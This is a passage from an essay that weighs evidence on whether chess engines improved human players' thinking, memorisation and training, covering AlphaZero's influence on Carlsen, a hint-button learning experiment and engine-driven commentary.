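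Ratings may also have fallen for reasons unconnected with engines. When young players improve faster than their ratings, they take points from established players, whose ratings drop even though they play no worse. Concern about this led FIDE, the international chess federation, to raise ratings below 2000 in March 2024, by 120 points for a player at 1700. But falling ratings alone wouldn't make the same two players draw more often. The recurring pairs are therefore the best evidence that play itself changed, though players who keep meeting the same opponents may not be typical.

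### How preparation gets into the figures

Players' better moves and steadier results may come from memorising moves they prepared with an engine. Once professionals know their next opponent, they look up that person's games in a database and pick a position that is likely to arise. They use an engine to find a sound move there that the opponent probably hasn't studied, then work through the likely replies with it and memorise an answer to each. Acher and Esnault (2016) describe this search for new moves as a daily routine for professionals in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*.

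The number of lines to memorize grows very quickly. If the opponent has three plausible replies at every turn, five turns produce 243 different lines and ten produce 59,049. Nobody can learn them all, so players study a few branches deeply and return to them often. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) supports this with data from more than 120 million games, in which skilled players repeated the same openings more than beginners did but had a wider range of responses within them.

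When an engine grades a prepared game, some of the moves it grades were chosen with an engine's help. Suppose a player loses an average of 10 centipawns per move when thinking unaided. In a 40-move game, the player recites the first 20 moves perfectly from memory and plays the rest as before. If a researcher discards the first ten moves to exclude preparation, ten memorized moves still remain among the other thirty. The average loss falls to 6.7 centipawns, an apparent improvement of a third, although the player thinks no better than before.

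Regan and colleagues considered the objection that Karpov would have played 50 to 100 points higher with modern databases. They replied that they were measuring the quality of the moves "irrespective of their provenance". That is reasonable for checking whether ratings are fair, since a remembered move wins games as well as a discovered one, but it doesn't help determine whether players understood the moves.

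Memory could also explain the extra draws. Ismail writes that because all the elite players prepare with engines, the best moves are common knowledge and often lead to draws. Two players who both know a safe line to the end can agree to a draw without either having to solve a problem.

A related trend is open to the same doubt. In *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues (2013) examined more than 70,000 high-level games from over 150 years and found that White's average advantage had grown to 0.17 pawns. They took this as a sign that chess players as a population were learning. But White's advantage comes from moving first, and learning better openings is the most direct way to keep it.

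### Play after the opening

If engines improved players' thinking, the gains should remain when memorised moves are excluded. The long-run study by Strittmatter and colleagues passes a basic version of this test because it left out "book moves", as the magazine Nautilus notes. But this doesn't exclude new moves that players found with an engine and saved for the right opponent, because those aren't yet in a book of known openings.

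Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked more closely at the best players in each year from 1985 to 2021, taking the top 20 overall, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade moves 11 to 60 of each game, a total of 11.6 million moves, about half of them played by opponents.

The play of the top 20 held steady until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only about 2 per cent, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had found a rise of more than 8 per cent for world champions and their opponents. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the samples, because a few champions may have gained more than the elite as a whole.

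The juniors improved more abruptly, with a jump in about 1999. Computers and the internet had reached them while they were still learning, and most of them had more room to improve. The record age for the youngest grandmaster fell at about the same time. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record of 15 years and 6 months stood until 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

Neural-network engines did not visibly improve the top players' accuracy, which fell in 2020 and 2021, the last two years in the data. Carlsen, who in 2019 called AlphaZero a hero of his, went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020, yet his moves were no more accurate than they had been in 2012 and 2013. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the spread of faster time limits left players less time to think, and that the pandemic may also have hurt their play. Those two years alone can't show that engines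 had stopped helping or that they never would help.

The earlier gain of 2 per cent is small enough that deeper memorised preparation between moves 11 and 20 might account for all of it. Excluding the first ten moves is probably not enough for the top 20 players, who often prepare much further than that. Ismail mentions a study of remote play that discarded the first fifteen for this reason. If preparation kept getting deeper after 2010 while overall quality stayed flat, the quality of the unprepared moves may even have fallen.

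A fixed cut-off is crude, since one game leaves known positions on move 6 and another on move 26. Acher and Esnault worked position by position, removing repeated positions and standard openings, which reduced 380 million positions from recorded games to 270 million. Grading each game from its first new position could still include moves a player had prepared beforehand. Thinking time would probably be a better guide, because players tend to play prepared moves in seconds, and a long think suggests that the preparation has run out. In one game of the 2024 title match, Cmiel picked out positions where the players had either gone wrong or thought for more than fifteen minutes. Comparing such moves across many years would come much closer to measuring thought.

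### Chess960 and unfamiliar openings

Chess960 removes most of the advantage of memorization, because players learn which of the 960 starting positions they will play only shortly before the game and can't prepare twenty moves for each.

The same people tend to do well at ordinary chess and Chess960. Wesley So beat Carlsen in the final of the first official Chess960 world championship in 2019, and Hikaru Nakamura won the next one in 2022. Both were already among the best in the world at ordinary chess. If elite chess were mainly a contest of memorised preparation, removing that preparation should have brought different players to the top. So the leading players have a great deal of skill that doesn't depend on it.

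This doesn't show that they have more of it than earlier champions had, because tournament results, like ratings, are relative. Grading the moves would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same grandmasters lost 12 centipawns per move in Chess960 and 9 in ordinary chess with the same time to think. Preparation could then account for at most about 3 centipawns per move, and probably less, because the odd starting positions also lead to unfamiliar pawn structures and piece placements, which are harder to judge even for someone who never memorises anything.

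Fischer introduced Chess960 in 1996, so he, Karpov and everyone before them left no Chess960 games from their best years to compare with today's. The variant can show how much current players depend on preparation, but not whether their unaided play has improved since engines arrived.

Players can also escape preparation in ordinary chess by choosing a less popular opening. The engine may rate it 20 centipawns below the main line, but it can still be a good choice if the opponent knows 25 moves of the main line and only six of this one. Both players then have to think early in the game. Carlsen has often chosen modest openings, evidently expecting to outplay people once they ran out of memorized moves.

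Ismail's figures are consistent with this. Carlsen and Anand lost almost the same number of points per game in title matches, but Carlsen scores higher on a measure that combines errors with results, because his opponents made more mistakes. Ismail takes this to mean that Carlsen provokes errors by departing from the engine's first choice. That conclusion follows partly from how the measure is calculated, since a player who makes no fewer errors than another and still wins more must have faced opponents who made more of them. The habit also predates engines. Fischer, who became champion in 1972, scores just as high in elite games as a whole, though he made more errors than Carlsen.

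The fashion for sidelines does show that good players don't think memory decides everything. Nobody would give up 20 centipawns to reach a position where both sides have to think unless they expected to think better than their opponent. But that expectation only compares two of today's players, so we can't infer from it whether either would out-think the champion of 1985.

### When good means similar to an engine

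Another problem with grading by engine is that, even if no one memorised anything, players could match the engine more often while playing hardly any better. Suppose the engine scores three moves at +0.20, +0.19 and +0.18, differences far too small to matter in a game between people. A player from 1985 might choose among them by taste and match the engine's first choice a third of the time. A player who grew up with engines, and has learned to prefer the kind of move they score highly, might match it half the time.

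Measures based on the size of the error are less affected by this, because choosing the third move loses only 2 centipawns. If players had only become more similar to engines, the improvement should appear mainly in matching moves and small errors, and much less in serious ones. Bilalić and colleagues report figures that fit this rather well. They correlated the top 20's results in each year with the strength of that year's best engine. The correlation was 0.70 for the share of matching moves and −0.69 for inaccuracies (errors of between half a pawn and a pawn). For blunders of two pawns or more it was only −0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance.

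However, an inaccuracy of more than half a pawn is too big to be a matter of taste, so the players did improve at something. Blunders are rare among the top 20, which makes a trend in them harder to detect. Any two things that both rise over several decades will correlate, so these numbers don't prove that engines caused the improvement.

How accurate players look also depends on how difficult their positions are. Regan and colleagues found that strong players make nearly twice the average error when they are about half a pawn ahead as when the position is almost level. A generation that prefers quiet, balanced positions will therefore look more accurate than one that seeks complications. This may be why José Raoul Capablanca, a champion of the 1920s known for his clear, simple style, got an intrinsic rating of 2936 for a tournament in New York in 1927. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*,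 by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists his accuracy among the counter-intuitive results that need further investigation.

### What can be concluded about top and ordinary players

It is fairly safe to say that top players in 2010 chose better moves than top players in 1990. The gain appears with different engines and different ways of counting errors, and some of it remains after researchers discard the early moves. But it is small in the broadest sample, and nobody has shown how much of it came from thinking at the board. Through 2021, there is no sign that neural-network engines made the very best players more accurate. Those players may still have learned new ideas from the engines, since replacing an old idea with an equally good new one doesn't change the average error.

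Ordinary tournament players probably saw a larger change after 2020, and memory is a less convincing explanation at their level. A player rated 1700 may know fifteen moves of an opening, but an equally rated opponent is likely to leave it on move 7, so the long memorised draws of elite chess can't be common. Greater caution or the months of online practice could explain much of the rise. Grading the recurring pairs' moves from the point where each game left known theory would show whether the players were defending better or just agreeing to draws sooner.

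## What players learned from training with engines

Practice with an engine may teach players to choose better moves, or it may let them skip the thinking they would have learned from. Results alone don't show which happened. The most useful evidence compares players who had an engine with similar players who didn't, or players who used the same engine in different ways.

### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

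The Cold War happened to allow a comparison between players with and without access to chess computers. The first commercial chess computer, a board with an engine built in, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had almost no access to these machines until about 1989, partly because a Western embargo restricted electronics exports. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union, and more than 500,000 of their games, between 1970 and 2000.

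Gaessler and Piezunka compared changes in players' ratings rather than the ratings themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Western players gained 30 rating points after 1977 and Soviet players of the same age gained 19 over the same years. The method treats 19 points as the gain Western players would have made without chess computers, and the other 11 as the computers' effect. The effect they actually found was also 11 points, which by the Elo formula raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.5 to about 0.516.

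Ratings could show this gain because only Western players had chess computers and they played Soviet players in international tournaments. The timing also fits. The two groups' ratings moved in parallel before 1977, and Western players pulled ahead while only they had the computers. Soviet players caught up after 1989, even though the collapse of Soviet state support for chess should have widened the gap.

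The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In games between the two regions, access to chess computers raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Even if every extra win replaced a draw, that would correspond to about 21 rating points rather than 11. Gaessler and Piezunka also knew only where players lived, not whether they owned a chess computer. Their figure therefore averages owners and non-owners together, and regular users probably gained more.

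Gaessler and Piezunka also graded 21 million moves with Stockfish. The average error fell by about a third of a centipawn per move, too little to distinguish from chance. In games where the player had White, it fell by a statistically significant 0.7 centipawns. Early machines opened every game the same way when they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves. Gaessler and Piezunka see the larger improvement with White as a sign that practice with the machines caused it. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the White and Black results could be due to chance, and part of the gain may come from rehearsing the same openings.

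Training with chess computers also made players slightly worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. A blunder, which the study defined as a move among the worst tenth, raised the opponent's chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access. Tired people make careless mistakes that machines don't, so players who trained with machines had less practice in punishing them. Gaessler and Piezunka write that these players did not learn to exploit human mistakes. That is a strong claim for a difference of less than three points. Even when their opponent blundered, players with access still won more often than they would have without it.

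The players who gained were weaker than the best machine on sale at the time, and they gained more in countries that held few tournaments. Players with access to a machine also entered fewer tournaments. This suggests that the machines replaced human opponents, who were scarce. Kramnik, who grew up in Russia, later listed strong, tireless sparring partners among the things he had lacked.

People who owned a chess computer in 1980 played against it as an opponent. They had to find every move themselves and then saw what went wrong, so the skill they gained was their own. The study is good evidence that people can learn by playing against a machine, but it is much weaker evidence about modern players, who can get the best move from a superhuman engine at any moment.

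### What Carlsen took from AlphaZero

Every professional could study AlphaZero's first games once they appeared in December 2017, so there was no group of grandmasters without access to compare with. Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta instead compared the play of the world's best players before and after the program's sudden arrival to see whether they had taken up its ideas. They concluded that at least Carlsen, who reached the highest classical rating in history, had done so and that others may have too, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas*.

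They emphasise the early advance of the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board, on the side where the opponent has castled. Suppose Black's king is on g8 with a bishop in front of it on g7 and pawns on f7, g6 and h7. White pushes a pawn from h2 to h4, h5 and then h6, where it attacks the bishop and forces it to leave. The pawn on h6 then keeps the king off g7 and stops the h7 pawn from moving forward to give the king room.

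The black king may stay boxed in for the rest of the game, although White has no immediate threat. If White's queen reaches g7, where the pawn protects it, the result is usually mate. A rook that reaches Black's back row may also give mate, because the king can't escape. Black must keep pieces at home to guard against both, so they can't be used elsewhere.

Black can stop the advance of White's h-pawn by putting a pawn on h5 first, but that pawn can no longer chase a white piece away from g5. The advance also takes three moves that White could have used to bring out pieces, and it removes a pawn from the shelter of White's king if White has castled kingside. It therefore tends to fail when Black can quickly open the centre and attack first.

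Players knew how to box in the enemy king with an advanced pawn long before AlphaZero. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*, writes that the idea is "not at all new" but that neural-network engines value it far more highly than older ones did. A boxed-in king may not hurt the defender for thirty moves, which is further ahead than most searches reach, so an engine will play for it only if its evaluation already counts the advanced pawn as an advantage.

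Carlsen used the plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in 2019. Nielsen (2019), who helped prepare for the game as head of Carlsen's analytical team, explains it in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*. While Mamedyarov's queen captured a pawn on the far side of the board, Carlsen advanced his rook's pawn to h6. Black's bishop retreated to the corner on h8, where a white pawn on e5 shut it in. Pushing the f-pawn might have freed the bishop, but it would have opened a diagonal towards Black's king. Nielsen judged that Black was strategically lost, despite being a pawn up and facing no immediate threat. Mamedyarov still drew the game.

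Two months earlier, in a game against Carlsen in Shamkir, Mamedyarov could have pushed his own rook's pawn to h3. He opened the file for his rook instead, as players traditionally would, and neither the live commentary nor the press conference discussed the alternative. The idea was evidently still unfamiliar, even to the world's best players.

A fast tie-break game between Carlsen and Wesley So shows the difference between copying a move and understanding it. Carlsen sacrificed a pawn on move 10, as AlphaZero had done in a training game. According to Nielsen, AlphaZero played the sacrifice only because its testers made it start from a position it rated as poor, where the sacrifice was the least bad move. Someone who memorised the move without knowing this might conclude that AlphaZero rated the whole opening as good.

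Against Maxim Matlakov, Carlsen followed an AlphaZero game in which White gave up a pawn and then slowly improved its position. He could not rely on memory alone, because Matlakov put his queen on a different square from AlphaZero's opponent. Carlsen kept to the plan, and even invited Matlakov to create a dangerous-looking pawn deep in White's half of the board, as AlphaZero had done with its opponent. Nielsen thinks Carlsen later had the right plan but chose the wrong move to carry it out. Carlsen also forgot a crushing continuation he had intended to play, but he still won.

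This is roughly how a person would play after learning an idea and not just a sequence of moves. Carlsen could apply the idea to a changed position, but he couldn't calculate the details as well as the engine. However, his team may have examined Matlakov's queen move before the game, and Nielsen is not a neutral witness.

Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He credited both AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov, a Russian grandmaster.

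The world's best players learned AlphaZero's ideas partly from two people who explained them in words, as well as from watching its moves. Nielsen recalls that after the first ten games, his team kept preparing with Stockfish because there was nothing else they could do. In his account, the real change came in January 2019 with the book *Game Changer*, by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. They had access to many more games and to AlphaZero's developers, who helped them test their hypotheses about why it played as it did. More direct teaching can also work. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

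The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that any of this improved play much, and on Marginal Revolution he sees "barely noticeable overall gains in move quality" from AlphaZero. He lists the main new ideas as the rook's pawn advance, the value of that pawn on h6, an occasional queen move into the corner, and renewed respect for some openings from the early twentieth century. He thinks chess gained far more from online practice and from finding talented players through the internet, and that even basic endgame study with ordinary engines helped more.

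Cowen offers no measurements, but his view fits the finding of Bilalić and colleagues that Carlsen's moves were no more accurate in these years than in 2012 and 2013. His other argument, that Carlsen went on to lose games after 2019, is weaker, because Carlsen's opponents could read the same book. An idea stops winning games once everyone knows how to meet it, even though they all understand more than before. So Carlsen could have learned new ideas, as González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta say, even if those ideas made little difference to his average move, as Cowen says.

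Professional Go players went through a similar change after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professionals did not change their strategy after seeing AlphaGo's moves. Their decisions improved only when open-source programs gave them some insight into the AI's reasoning. A player could enter any move and see the estimated chance of winning and the expected replies, though the programs explained nothing in words. Shin and colleagues later graded 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that quality rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived, and that moves nobody had played before became more common and more often good. In a separate study, Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals gained more than older ones, and less skilled professionals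 more than the best. Go therefore shows a clearer improvement among experts than chess does, perhaps because Go professionals got superhuman programs suddenly instead of after decades of gradual improvement in the software.

### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani directly tested whether help from an engine can hinder learning, in a 12-week training programme for 216 chess club members. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the participants had at least a year of training and that about half were 18 or younger. They received a small payment, with bonuses of up to $150.

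*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's own page, describes training games that all the players played against an engine set to their level. When a critical position arose, a message told them there was an optimal move but did not reveal it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the missed move and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly assigned some of the players to a version that also had a button to reveal the best move, and the idea behind it, at any time.

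Players without the button improved by 64 per cent, and players with it by 30 per cent, as Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. These figures describe performance on the study's own tests, so they can't be converted into rating points. During the training games the players with the button did better at first, but the others eventually caught up with them, and on tests without help the players with the button did much worse. Tests some weeks after the training still showed the gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

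Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would have reduced their gain from 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, but they gained only 30 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what happened within the games. Help reduced learning when players requested it on problems that were hard but within their reach. It did little harm on trivial or hopelessly difficult positions, as one would expect if people learn most from problems they can just about solve.

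The players knew that getting tips on request had drawbacks, and one told the researchers that the option "won't win me games against humans later on". Yet they went from asking for about five tips per game in the first week to eleven in the last, or one every three or four moves according to Knowledge at Wharton. When the researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40 per cent of the players with the button chose to have no tips, the most popular answer in that group.

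Skill gave no protection in the experiment, where strong and weak players alike relied on the button. Motivation did help. Players who had spent more hours on chess before the study lost less, though even they learned less than similar players without the button. These results may not apply to professionals, because the strongest participants were strong only by chess club standards. No grandmasters took part, and a grandmaster has far more motivation and far more knowledge that doesn't depend on the engine.

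The experiment found that one group learned more slowly, but both groups improved. Glessmer reports that both also learned more than club members outside the study, though those members may have differed in other ways. The experiment therefore doesn't show that grandmasters lose skill by consulting an engine every day. It does give good reason to worry about talented children, who still have most of their learning ahead of them and now have superhuman engines on their phones.

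### When players decide how to use the engine

Most players use engines outside experiments. On Lichess, anyone can request a free engine analysis that marks the errors in a finished game and gives the best moves. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) examined how 52,000 players used this feature on their first fifty rated games against computer opponents. The players' average rating was about 1590.

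Players asked for an engine analysis of 21 per cent of the games they won and only 11 per cent of those they lost. In the raw figures, they improved slightly after analysing losses and got slightly worse after analysing wins. After adjusting for motivation, Riedl and Bogert found no average effect from either kind of analysis. They concluded that motivated players would have improved just as much without the engine.

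That conclusion depends on adjusting for players' motivation, which is difficult because nobody can observe it directly. Riedl and Bogert relied on indirect signals, such as whether a player had used the feature before and how many other people used it that day. But a player who tries the feature for the first time may well be unusually enthusiastic about chess just then, so the first of these signals may itself be tied to motivation. The games also cover a short time, averaging 53 days for players who reached fifty games. The data make it doubtful that a casual glance at the engine's verdict teaches much, but they can't rule out benefits from years of careful analysis.

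Stronger players appeared to gain more from each engine analysis than weaker ones, although Riedl and Bogert did not adjust that comparison for motivation. With the chess computers of the 1980s, weaker players gained more. This may be because those computers served as opponents, and almost anyone can learn from an opponent who beats them. An analysis lists errors and better moves, which only helps a player who can work out the reasons behind them.

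The study also found that openings became less varied. Riedl and Bogert compared the days before and after 42 updates to the website. Players chose a narrower range of openings after updates that involved the analysis feature, and a wider range after other updates. The classification was rough, because it relied on whether an update's release notes contained the word "analysis". Still, players who had used more analysis were more likely to repeat their recent openings. If many players consult the same engine, some may be adopting its preferences without learning the reasons for them.

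### Gukesh's late start

Gukesh, who won the world championship in 2024 at age 18, is a popular example of the opposite approach. Vishnu Prasanna, the grandmaster who coached him as a boy, reportedly kept him away from engines until he was about grandmaster strength. Gukesh had to calculate positions himself and couldn't check his answers with an engine.

Gukesh's career shows that a child born in 2006 didn't need to use engines from the start to become world champion. It is unclear whether waiting helped him, because a boy with his talent and work ethic might have risen just as quickly with an engine. Juniors improved sharply around 1999, when computers and the internet reached them, which suggests that early access helped many young players.

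Gukesh could still learn engines' ideas from his coach, his books and his opponents, and as a professional he prepares with engines like everyone else. To learn more from his example, researchers would have to compare him with equally promising children whose coaches let them train with engines. His training is consistent with the button experiment but adds little evidence.

### Asking for an answer or testing one's own

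Players can learn more from an engine if they choose a move before consulting it. In the beginner's opening with the early queen move, a player who turns the engine on first sees the g-pawn move and may accept it and go on to the next position. A player who first settles on moving the knight to f6 and then enters that move sees that it allows mate, and so learns which threat they overlooked.

The players in the experiment who had no button always worked in this second way, committing to a move before learning whether it was right. Owners of early chess computers did much the same, except that the computer played a move in reply instead of showing whether theirs was right. In both cases, the player had already done some thinking that the response could correct.

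Testing a move against an engine is harder for a grandmaster. The engine rarely refutes the grandmaster's move with a mate. It may only rate another move 15 centipawns higher, with nothing in the line to explain the difference. The grandmaster can then spend time trying to defend their own move against the engine, changing the position until the drawback becomes visible or there seems to be none that a person could exploit.

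Players preparing for a particular opponent rarely have time to guess each move before checking the engine's choice, because a professional may learn in the evening whom they will play the next afternoon. Even players who train by testing their own ideas therefore often prepare for games by asking the engine for moves.

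## How commentators and annotators explain games when an engine is available

Annotators write notes on finished games, and commentators discuss games during play. Both have to explain why a move is good, while a player who gets a move from an engine only has to play it. Strong players were annotating and commentating long before engines existed, so there is a public record of their reasons from before and after engines.

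### Notes before engines

C. J. S. Purdy, who edited the magazine *Chess World*, wrote in 1946 that an annotator should "enter into the mind of the player, and explain his ideas". The Chess.com article *Do You Like Annotated Games?* gives an example of the kind of note found in old books, in which a grandmaster explains that he was afraid to take a pawn on b2 because his queen would have been too far from the kingside, where his opponent could attack. Readers can apply that reason in their own games.

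Before engines, readers had no easy way of telling whether an annotator's explanation was true. Edward Winter, a chess historian who has collected examples of annotation, warns against "annotating by result", which means making all the winner's moves look good and all the loser's look bad. Pablo Morán's book about Alexander Alekhine, who became world champion in 1927, praises one opening move with an exclamation mark in a game that Alekhine won with White. When the same position arises in a later game, with Alekhine playing Black, the book criticises White's move and recommends another.

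Sometimes a stronger player showed that a published note was wrong. In 1985 the magazine *CHESS* criticised a queen retreat by Robert Hübner in a game against Kasparov, apparently because a columnist had asked why Hübner didn't push his a-pawn at once. Kasparov then published his own notes, in which he called the retreat an excellent idea and gave a short line refuting the pawn move. He identified moves 27 and 30 as Hübner's fatal mistakes, which neither the magazine nor the columnist had mentioned.

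Players' explanations of their own games weren't reliable either. The British master William Hartston complained in 1980 that most players gave in to the temptation "to justify their decisions rather than explain them". So people were inventing reasons after the fact well before they had engines to help them.

### Checking Alekhine's notes with an engine

In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, Kingston used the engine Rybka 3 to check the notes in Alekhine's book on the New York tournament of 1924. Kingston ignored differences of about half a pawn and still found something to correct or add in about two-thirds of the 110 games.

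In his notes on the game between Richard Réti and Géza Maróczy, Alekhine considered what would have happened if White had taken a pawn on move 22. His variation ends with White a pawn ahead but under pressure. Black's rook on e2 attacks a bishop on d2, and White's a-pawn stands behind that bishop on the same row. Alekhine wrote that White could not save the a-pawn, because Black was threatening to bring a bishop to c5. From there the bishop would join the rook in attacking f2, next to White's king.

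With Rybka's help, Kingston found that White can defend by moving a rook to d1, which protects the bishop. If Black carries out the threat, White blocks the attack on f2 by moving the bishop to e3. Black can exchange bishops and then take the a-pawn, but White's rook gives check on d8 and then captures Black's other bishop, which is undefended on a8. Black does better to abandon the threat, but then White drives Black's rook away and keeps an advantage of about 1.65 pawns.

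Alekhine's conclusion about the a-pawn was wrong, and so was his reason, since the threat doesn't work. But Rybka's analysis also showed that Black could have avoided a queen exchange earlier in the variation and played for an attack, so Alekhine's errors don't prove that White should have taken the pawn on move 22.

Alekhine made a different kind of mistake in other notes. He criticised his own 24th move against Frederick Yates and recommended a bishop move instead, but he had considered only one reply to the bishop move. Another reply leads to a draw, and Rybka rated the move he had played as the best. In Savielly Tartakower's win over Efim Bogoljubow, Alekhine was sure that Black's fatal error came on move 46. According to Kingston, Black could probably still have held the game on move 51, so Alekhine's note probably pointed readers to the wrong position.

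Kingston also says that Alekhine was right much more often than not, and that many of his errors come near the end of long variations. Rybka could not assess most of his strategic advice. A current engine evaluates such positions far better, but it would still give only a score and a line of moves. If Alekhine wrote that White was better because of a weak square, and the engine also scored the position as better for White, the weak square might still have contributed little to White's advantage.

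### The evaluation bar

Live commentators have less time than annotators, and their audience can check them immediately. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied 271 hours of commentary from 2013 to 2024 on world championship matches and the Candidates tournaments, which select the challenger. At the 2013 championship, the commentators worked without an engine and told viewers they were offering a human perspective. Viewers with an engine could see when the commentators had misjudged the position.

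The following year's championship broadcast introduced a compromise that became standard. An evaluation bar next to the board shows which side the engine rates as better and by how much, but the broadcast doesn't show the engine's recommended moves. The commentators therefore know the evaluation but have to work out the reasons for themselves.

According to Anicker, commentators usually start from the engine's evaluation bar and quickly take back an opinion that the bar contradicts. When they want to praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they tend to call it good "practically speaking", a phrase that occurs 24 times in the transcripts. Anicker concludes that it would be misleading to say that humans do the commentary. This conclusion seems too strong, because the bar doesn't supply any reasons. It also rests on a reading of selected passages, and Anicker gives no count of how often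 commentators changed their minds.

The official broadcast of the 2026 title match offers more than an evaluation bar. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) lists a move predictor and estimates of each side's winning chances, alongside commentary from the grandmasters Peter Svidler, Peter Leko and Maurice Ashley. Ashley has described the challenge of commentary as "making 32 wooden pieces come alive", which takes more than assessing the position correctly.

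Chess fans argued about the evaluation bar during the 2024 Candidates tournament. Next Level Chess defended it as a quick score for inexperienced viewers, who can't follow a grandmaster discussing a tactic seven moves deep. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer whose website showed live engine analysis of Carlsen's games, had made a similar point about televised chess, telling Wilkenfeld that without the computer "the drama wouldn't be there in the same way".

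In *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, Say Chess thought the real complaint was about commentary style. Chess.com had merged with a rival, chess24, where Svidler and Jan Gustafsson used to analyse slow games at a slow pace. Chess.com's own announcers looked for drama in the players' faces and in swings of the evaluation bar. FIDE's channel hired Svidler and Gustafsson for the 2026 Candidates, so there was evidently still demand for the older style. Winter, in an addition to *Chess Broadcasts on the Internet* (2015), called them an exceptionally good choice.

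The American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, whom Winter considers the best of the internet commentators, works without an engine. "No, I don't look at the computer, full stop," he said in an interview with Gluhovsky, in *Yasser Seirawan*. His viewers can already see that White is ahead by 1.6 pawns, but he says the engine doesn't show them that "the square b6 is the problem". He also tells them when a position would frighten him, even if the engine has a defence. This explains why a person might go wrong there, which an evaluation based on best play leaves out.

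Seirawan remembers breaking his rule once, in a queen ending between Anish Giri and Wesley So. He apologised to the audience, said the ending was all calculation, and turned the engine on. It showed Giri ahead by 47 pawns. After Giri moved it showed 0.00, meaning equal, and after So moved it returned to 47. This went on for about eight moves. The reason for these swings was some twenty moves ahead. Seirawan could tell the audience which moves were mistakes, but he says he couldn't understand either evaluation.

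### When the audience has the answer

At the 2019 World Cup, Alexander Grischuk made a queen move against Ding Liren that an engine scored at almost three pawns in Black's favour. Spectators online called it a blunder. Ding thought for nearly seven minutes, missed the winning reply and played a move that left the position about level. Shah (2019), an International Master and commentator, then explained what Ding had to see to win. Black has to give up a knight on move 20 and then, on move 21, make a quiet rook move rather than take a white knight, because taking it only draws.

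An automatic post-game review would probably call Ding's reply a blunder. These reviews label a move by how far the evaluation drops, and here it dropped by nearly three pawns, about as much as if he had left a bishop where a pawn could take it. The label doesn't distinguish an oversight any club player would notice from one that took seven moves of precise calculation to see. Many sites also give each player an accuracy score, which Anicker describes as a measure of how closely the player's moves matched the engine's. Purdy used to worry that writers gave students the wrong impression by condemning very slight errors, and a review program can now condemn such errors in every game its users play.

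Shah had made a similar mistake. At a tournament in Qatar in 2015, the Indian grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna got into trouble in the opening, but his opponent missed the best move and Harikrishna won. Shah, who had looked at the game with an engine, told him at breakfast the next day that he had been lucky, because a bishop move to e4 would have left him in deep trouble. Harikrishna asked what would have happened if he had simply castled.

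Shah had no answer. Castling was not among the engine's first three choices, so he hadn't looked at it. When he went back to the position, he found that White keeps a clear advantage, but only by letting Black take a pawn with check. The engine's evaluation was right, but Shah had repeated it confidently without knowing what it depended on.

### True reasons and convenient ones

Kingston compares the engine to instant replay in sport, which can overrule even the best referee. The comparison is fair for claims like Alekhine's about the a-pawn, and chess books are more accurate because of such corrections. Commentators benefit too, since the evaluation bar can keep them from spending ten minutes on an attack that doesn't work. Good commentators have little to fear from being checked, and Seirawan imagines himself at home with a computer, checking Svidler's rapid variations and finding each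 time that "Peter's right".

The opposing worry is that commentators now look at the engine's evaluation first and then find a reason to fit it. Suppose White pushes a pawn in front of the king, and the evaluation bar falls by a pawn and a half because the pawn no longer guards a square that a black knight will reach in four moves. The commentator says instead that the push has weakened the king. Nothing on the screen shows that this explanation is wrong, so viewers learn the wrong reason why the move was bad.

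This is annotating by result again, with the engine's evaluation bar in place of the result. The bar is a much better guide than the result to who stands better, because a player can win after a bad move, but it can also mislead. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman writes in *Speelman's Agony #63* that he believed his engine when it showed Black winning a very complicated endgame. When he gave it more time, it showed that White could hold. Any reasons he had already written down for Black's win would have supported a false conclusion.

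Some annotators avoid giving false reasons for moves by giving few reasons at all. According to *Do You Like Annotated Games?*, a note on the b2 pawn in a modern book would say that Black could take it, then give two pages of variations. Such a note may well be correct, but readers could have got it from their own engine.

Engines have probably improved explanations most where a claim depends on a short forced line that a reader can check. They help much less with general reasons such as a weak square or an exposed king, which commentators rely on most when they talk to a wide audience. Some evidence suggests that people choose these general reasons to match the engine's evaluation bar, but it consists mainly of Anicker's quotations and stories like Shah's.

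### Asking for the reason first

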